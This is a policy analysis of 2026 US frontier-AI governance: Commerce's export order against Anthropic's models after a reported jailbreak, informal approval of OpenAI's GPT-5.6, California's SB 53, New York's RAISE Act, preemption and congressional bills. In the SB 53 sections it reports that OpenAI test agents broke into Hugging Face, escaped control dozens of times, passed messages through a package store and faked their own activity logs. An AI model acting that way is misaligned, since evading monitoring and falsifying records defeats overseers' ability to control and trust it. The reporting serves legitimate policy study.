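Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule. The agency does not have to invite public comment first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications.

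Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials some factual basis for that fear. But the regulation is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Denmark, and the firm found no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

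A more basic problem is that people who use a hosted model never receive the model. Its weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and users send text and get text back. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling:

| What counts as the export | Fit with export law | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, since they are the technology itself | Foreign employees who can reach the weights, but not ordinary users |
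| Particular answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to build or use a controlled item | Foreign users who get such answers |
| Any use of the model | Poor, since BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules | Every foreign user |

Only the last reading produces a ban as broad as Lutnick's. Mayer Brown lists three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

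The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories could copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Access could then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. Engineers can also work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. It is hard to see why the mere possibility of copying should matter more for an AI model.

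Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which authorities Commerce was using. Rozenshtein, too, doubted that remote use was an export.

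The Trump administration had given up a better tool. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have put model weights on the government's list of controlled items, but in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, calling it a burden on innovation. Listing weights would not have covered ordinary users, but it would have settled whether any part of a model is controlled technology.

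### Reasons and appeals

Lutnick named the risk of foreign military use, but Anthropic said he gave no specific details of the government's concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent him twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and which official would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the 2018 act that Lutnick had cited. Kessler's testimony suggests it had not followed at least the interagency part.

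A company in Anthropic's position has few options. It can apply for the license or ask the under secretary who runs BIS to reconsider, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime, and in this case the under secretary's boss had signed it. Judicial review is more limited than usual because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its usual provisions for judicial review. A challenger must generally argue that the agency exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it reasoned badly.

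One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. It dropped the case after the controls ended, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes, so the court never decided whether using a model is an export. An agency can avoid that ruling indefinitely by lifting its orders within weeks.

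### Who decided

Trump made the final decision, in the sense that Lutnick called Amodei at his direction, but many officials contributed to it. Bessent heard the complaint first and had led the response to Mythos since the spring, because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined the tense calls on June 12. His office, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA later took part in the technical talks. Sacks publicly defended the order, although he no longer ran AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described influence passing from Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan, who was preparing to leave, to a broader group of officials and aides.

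No law establishes who settles a dispute over a model's release, so access to the right person mattered a lot. Jassy could reach Bessent within a day, while the security experts who thought the finding was minor had to write an open letter after the decision.

CAISI's role is less clear. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments. But only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter, so any new tests must have been quick. Transformer's account, in which CAISI's findings had little effect on the shutdown, still seems right. CAISI did influence the restoration, when it and the NSA told Anthropic to make more fixes.

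Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness led to the order.

The contest continued after the models came back online. Senior officials met almost daily over the following months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

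### Was the order justified?

The strongest defense of the order is that some harm cannot be undone. A foreign intelligence service that uses a model to find a flaw in a power grid still knows about the flaw after the model goes offline. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an analysis by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the view that a government that fears such a leak should stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled humans, and Fable was the same model with safeguards. Officials had no statute written for this situation. Just Security observes that a government unwilling to regulate AI safety more broadly may be left with only one-off private orders.

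On the specific finding, though, the evidence favors Anthropic. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the outside experts also said that other leading models had the same issue. If so, removing Fable did little to hinder foreign spies, who could use another model.

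The order is even harder to defend for Mythos 5. Its users were selected partners who already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. Officials may have had other reasons, such as the dispute over the partner list, but the order took a defensive tool away from organizations that were using it to repair important software.

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bills in Congress would give officials that power. The emergency argument can excuse the lack of such a process on June 12, but it is a weaker excuse for keeping Fable offline for almost three weeks without telling the public what Anthropic had to do to restore it.

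### GPT-5.6 and approval without a license

In late June, before the restrictions on Anthropic had ended, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

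OpenAI agreed and on June 26 announced a limited preview "at their request", as Fortune (2026) quotes it, but said that a staggered release was not its preferred approach. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

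The White House rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the June 2 order, which rules out mandatory licensing. The official is correct about the law, and the two companies' situations differed in an important way. OpenAI waited about two weeks, while Anthropic, under a legal order, lost a product it had already launched.

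In practice, the administration was approving releases. Two weeks after Commerce forced a rival's models offline, OpenAI reluctantly limited a finished product to government-approved customers until officials were satisfied. Kessler later made the threat explicit, telling Congress that developers who skip the voluntary process now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

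In July, CNBC reported that the administration had also begun dictating which organizations could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (reprinted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* later described a place on the "trusted partner" list as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

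Informal approval is quick and flexible, but a licensing statute would normally specify what a company has to prove, how long the agency may take and where to appeal. OpenAI had none of this information, and it could not learn from Anthropic's case because it could not see those negotiations. A large developer can send engineers to Washington for weeks to find out what officials want, but a small one may not be able to afford to.

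Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, and the export order followed. Two cases in one summer do not prove that every developer needs permission, and a company with better relations with the government or a less capable model might safely ignore a request.

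## State AI safety laws and the attempts to override them

In the summer of 2026, federal officials controlled two companies' releases with a private letter and an informal request. By then, some state legislatures had passed statutes that define frontier developers, list their duties and set fines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, described in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The White House and some members of Congress have tried since 2025 to override state AI laws, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law.

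### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had proposed SB 1047 earlier that year. It would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to keep a way of shutting the models down, and to hire outside auditors every year. Eight of California's representatives in Congress wrote to Newsom and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. In his veto message, Newsom objected that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

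Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. A month later, Wiener rewrote SB 53 to fit the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A California Assembly analysis shows that one draft still required yearly outside audits, delayed to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final version dropped the audit requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by technology companies.

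Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. He presented it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Like the bill he had vetoed, SB 53 uses computing power to determine which models it covers.

### What the two laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order used the same number, but SB 53 also counts the computing that goes into later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

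- publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and responds to incidents
- follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with reasons
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them
- send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally
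- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

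The duty to follow the published framework is the strongest part of the law, because it makes an otherwise voluntary commitment legally binding. But each company writes its own framework, and according to another California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company that promises little can therefore comply easily, and the duty may even lead companies to promise less.

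New York started with a stricter bill that required an annual independent audit with a published report, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. That version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

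New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's deadline. New York is also setting up an office with broad power to write rules inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office shares enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which the law firm O'Melveny puts at up to $1 million per violation. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives New York's penalties as $1 million for a first violation, rising to $3 million for later ones.

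| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | The same |
| Must publish | Safety framework; report with each new model | The same |
| Incident reports due | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
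| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Penalties sought by | Attorney General | The new office and the Attorney General, for different duties |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $1 million | $1 million, rising to $3 million |

### The break-in that companies did not have to report

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the incident reports and the summaries on internal use through an online portal described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 exempts these filings from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't read or count them. At a state hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

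At the hearing on July's Hugging Face break-in, a Cal OES official testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, even though it seemed to be the kind of event the law was meant to cover.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or a catastrophe that has already happened. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

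Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed the fourth category soon after the attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, although little was known about whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests of deception probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill. The last condition was the hardest to meet, since an attack with no injuries and limited costs falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

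Later evidence strengthens the case for reporting. In late August, after the Cal OES official testified, the outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs look a lot like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring, but lawyers could still argue about whether they demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to report an incident only after establishing that it shows deception or a growing danger, but officials need the report to find that out. They would require brief reports on a wider range of events, before anyone gets hurt, and let regulators adjust the list of events. Cal OES defends the narrow definition, saying that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Trivial reports could certainly overwhelm a small office, but it is hard to call a two-day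 attack by 700 agents on another company trivial.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws have the same gap. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local the vetoed bill would have moved state policy forward by roughly two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed it, said they had no regrets, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better. SB 1047's audits would have begun in 2026, so an auditor might well have examined OpenAI's testing environment before July. No one knows whether the auditor would have noticed that agents could pass messages through a store of software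 packages.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He relied on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which legislators did not write with AI in mind.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper supervision. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and misled the public by describing its testing as secure and closely monitored. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of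 agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

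The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it named. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could instead count each customer reached by a false statement, in which case a million customers would mean $2.5 billion in penalties for each entity. The other demands may matter more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models and to give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful.

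The likely reason for not using SB 53, whose maximum penalty is 400 times larger, is that it covers less conduct. Its ban on false statements applies to statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own framework, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices of any kind, and nuisance law lets a judge order a company to stop endangering the public even if the company made no false statements.

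The attorney general also has subpoena power, which CAISI lacks, but the subpoena his office served on OpenAI on September 30 had not settled the basic facts seven weeks later. According to the complaint, the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the office.

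Other states have also turned to general consumer law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reported that eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14 over the safety of ChatGPT, accusing the company of unfair and deceptive trade practices. Those suits mostly concern harm to children and other users and have little to do with frontier risks. But they affect the argument over preemption, because a federal law that overrode only statutes about AI could let all nine suits proceed, while a broadly worded one might end them.

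### Whether the states can check what companies file

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but it doesn't require any office to routinely check whether a company's framework is adequate or whether the company follows it. The attorney general can investigate when something goes wrong, but before then the state depends heavily on employees who are willing to speak up.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to carry out California's SB 53, defends the law's basic design. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, which the government then verifies. For verification, the report says the state will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure officials get enough information about serious incidents.

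California has begun to hire people who could do this. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined Cal OES, but another writer has gone to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Like the federal government, the state has to compete with AI companies for the same few specialists.

New York's arrangement looks stronger on paper. Large developers will fund the new office through assessments, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. CAISI has no such source of money. The office's parent department also has experience examining powerful companies, although its bank examiners may not know how to test a model for hacking skills. The office's first annual report is not due until 2028.

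Arnold and Llerena point out that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security threats. Sharing information with federal experts could make up for some of this, but some state laws limit what agencies may pass on from companies' reports about internal use of their models. SB 53 restricts access to those reports to people with a specific need to know. That protects trade secrets and perhaps public safety, but it could also prevent a warning from reaching the federal testers best able to understand it.

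### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In 2025, before either law existed, Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate was using a special budget procedure that allows a bill to pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real connection to the budget. Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that states would have to refrain from regulating AI to receive it.

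Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about protections for children and musicians, then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day and proposed removing the moratorium altogether. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. By the time of the vote, the compromise had collapsed, supporters of the moratorium could see that they would lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. But the episode showed that a pause on state law with no federal rules to replace it could not attract a simple majority.

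Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

### The December 2025 order

Trump then acted alone. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that called for a single, minimally burdensome national policy on AI and set out several ways to put pressure on states:

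- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of the most burdensome state laws.
- States with laws on that list would lose access to part of a $42 billion federal broadband program, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- White House advisers were to draft a federal law to override state ones, with exceptions for areas such as child safety, data centers and states' own purchases of AI.

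The order revived the link to broadband money that had failed in the Senate five months earlier. It could not override any state law by itself, since only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation can do that. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a particular state law is already illegal. One argument in the order is that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers in other states must raise pigs for pork sold in California. That decision makes the argument harder to win against a law that, like SB 53, treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike.

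Trump's order did not obviously deter governors from signing AI laws. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and California enacted two more AI statutes in September 2026.

Since then, federal action has mostly targeted other kinds of state law. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. The department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view in someone else's case, as the left-leaning news site Raw Story reported in *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In July an administration proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

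The Justice Department appears not to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A suit would be awkward, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose practices they already claim to have, and OpenAI has asked for a stricter version. In November the department formed a second AI task force, this one to coordinate cases about the misuse of AI and act as the department's main link to the SI Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

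### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. People in Texas or Ohio don't elect California's legislature, but they would still be affected if a California law delayed a model or made it worse. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states.

Overlapping state laws can also conflict. A company dealing with an incident in 2027 will have three days to report it to New York and 15 to California, while its engineers are still investigating. This conflict is small because the company can meet the shorter deadline. Conflicts will become harder to manage if New York's office uses its power to write rules and other states adopt their own audits, definitions and tests. One state could require a company to publish details that another requires it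 to keep secret.

Small companies would suffer most from a patchwork of state laws, since a firm with ten employees cannot keep up with 50 legislatures. This argument is strong for ordinary AI laws, such as rules on hiring software, but weaker for frontier laws, which put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

National security is probably the best argument for a federal rule. State officials normally have no access to classified intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons programs, and a state emergency office is poorly suited to keeping the earliest warnings about a dangerous model.

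California's legislators accept some of this reasoning. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The legislators evidently saw no benefit in letting local governments regulate the same companies separately.

### The case for state action

States have acted much faster than Congress. California went from a veto to a signed frontier AI law in one year, while Congress has still not passed one. If Congress had adopted the proposed ten-year moratorium in 2025, states could not have enforced such a law until 2035.

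State laws also produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* argues that California's experience can inform federal policy, and it already has. The Hugging Face break-in exposed the flaw in California's definition of an incident with little harm, before Congress could copy it into a national law that might take a decade to amend. States would produce more evidence if their laws differed more, but they largely stopped testing alternatives after New York weakened its bill to match California's. The remaining differences, such as New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and its dedicated office, are worth watching in 2027.

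The similarity of these laws weakens the complaint about a patchwork. Both also offer a way to reduce duplication without preemption. California's law lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least about as strict, and New York's office can similarly approve federal standards. A company would then report once, to the federal government. The states could still withdraw their approval if a later president gutted the federal rule, which has been a realistic concern since January 2025.

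State laws also put pressure on Congress, because they give companies facing several state regulators a reason to ask for a federal statute. Many state officials want one too. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

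### The preemption bargain

Companies want one national rule, and only Congress can reliably give them one. Preemption is therefore the main thing lawmakers can offer companies in return for binding duties. Safety advocates see state law as their only binding protection, so they will not give it up for a weak federal standard. If this description is right, a deal should be possible on a federal law that is strict enough for the advocates and uniform enough for the companies.

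The two sides may still fail to agree, even though some national rules would benefit both. Suppose safety rules are scored from 0 (no rules) to 10 (strict licensing), and today's state laws score 4. Suppose also that differences between states add 2 to companies' burden through legal work and uncertainty, bringing it to 6. Companies would then accept any single national rule up to 6, and advocates would accept anything of 4 or more. A national rule at 5 would make both sides better off.

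If advocates expect the states to reach 7 after the next serious accident, they will refuse any national rule below 7. Companies that do not share that expectation will still refuse anything above 6, so no deal is possible. A deal is also impossible if companies expect courts or the White House to cut state laws to 1. Their burden would then be 1 + 2 = 3, so they would reject the 4 that advocates need. Both sides can reasonably prefer to wait, because each thinks time favors it.

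Recent events have given both sides grounds for that belief. After the break-in and the lawsuits, states seem likely to get tougher. Advocates may expect better terms once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, although Trump can veto bills for two more years. The administration shares companies' dislike of state regulation, but it has done little so far to free them from SB 53.

Negotiators have tried to make the trade easier. The original proposal by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have preempted state law for three years. A time limit lowers the risk for advocates, since states get their powers back if Congress does nothing, but it also makes preemption less valuable to companies, which would have to plan for the return of state rules almost as soon as they had adapted to federal ones. Three years is also a long time in AI, as the leading companies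 were just making their first promises to Biden three years before the Hugging Face break-in.

In September 2026 Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were discussing a broader deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that their draft would override state AI laws but also require developers to guard against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. This is closer to what advocates might accept in place of state law, if the agency in charge had the staff to use its powers.

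The three leading frontier bills of late 2026 take the opposite approach. They would set a national minimum and let states such as California and New York keep or pass stricter laws. Advocates can support such a bill without giving anything up. Companies would take on federal duties and still face stricter state laws, so the bills' sponsors need either another way to win their support or enough votes to pass a law without it.

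## The frontier AI bills in Congress

None of the three frontier bills has come close to passing. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported that the two chambers had dozens of AI bills. House committees approved eleven of them in the summer of 2026, but the full House had not voted on any by September 17, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That week the House did pass a bill on what data centers pay for electricity. By early December Congress still had not enacted a frontier safety law that year, although members had made two stronger proposals in the previous three weeks.

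Congress has had plenty of information about AI. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley that the government should license the most powerful models. Later that year, Senate leaders held nine closed forums on AI with executives, researchers and advocates. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how openly OpenAI supported licensing then and how far the politics have moved since. Failure is the normal outcome for a bill, since only about one in fifty becomes law in a typical Congress.

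### From one draft to three bills

The current bills grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. The draft would have written CAISI into law, given it $100 million a year, and had it oversee independent verification organizations, which are private auditors licensed by the government. It would also have overridden some state laws for three years.

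Charlie Bullock thought the bill was the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. Others disliked it for different reasons. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society groups and labor, and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

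In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill allows 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including rules on the minimum contents of a company's safety framework.

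The summary's definition of a critical safety incident is close to California's, but it usefully counts a loss of control as an incident in itself, while California counts one only if someone dies or is injured. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified under the summary's definition. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, the date on the summary, so the drafters almost certainly chose the wording before they knew of it.

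Safety groups wanted more from the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that it still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer preempts stronger state laws. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. It has no Republican backers, while the July bill had three. The sponsors haven't said publicly that the change on preemption was the reason, but that explanation fits the bargain both sides had been trying to strike.

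Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, who published an outline on November 19. Hashim and colleagues compared all three:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
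|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Regulator | New body in Commerce | New body in Commerce | New body in Commerce |
| Who tests models | Licensed private auditors | Licensed private auditors | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval needed before each release | Binding, and set by the government |
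| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary |
| Stricter state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Private auditors can expand to meet demand for testing, but the companies they test would be their customers, and the industry barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier proposal for a federal framework, points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be both faster and more independent. Placing eight evaluators at each of five companies would take 40 people. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per CAISI employee, they would cost $14 million a year, more than CAISI's entire current appropriation.

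Under SAFE, evaluators would also test a model before the company used it internally, so the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack would have needed a test first. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue without having to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it. Stating this kind of liability as a principle is easier than drafting a workable standard for it. The institute's commentary raised this problem with the framework it reviewed, which stated liability for severe harm as a single principle and left the standard for later.

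The most unusual part of SAFE covers AI systems that do the research needed to build their successors. CAISI could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them, and could then enforce those limits. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

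A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track such systems. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development.

### When the SAFE draft would start to work

Most of SAFE's duties would begin 18 months after enactment. Suppose the new Congress moved very fast and the president signed the bill in March 2027:

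| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | The bill becomes law, and the Commerce Secretary can issue emergency orders almost immediately |
| September 2028 | Most other duties begin |
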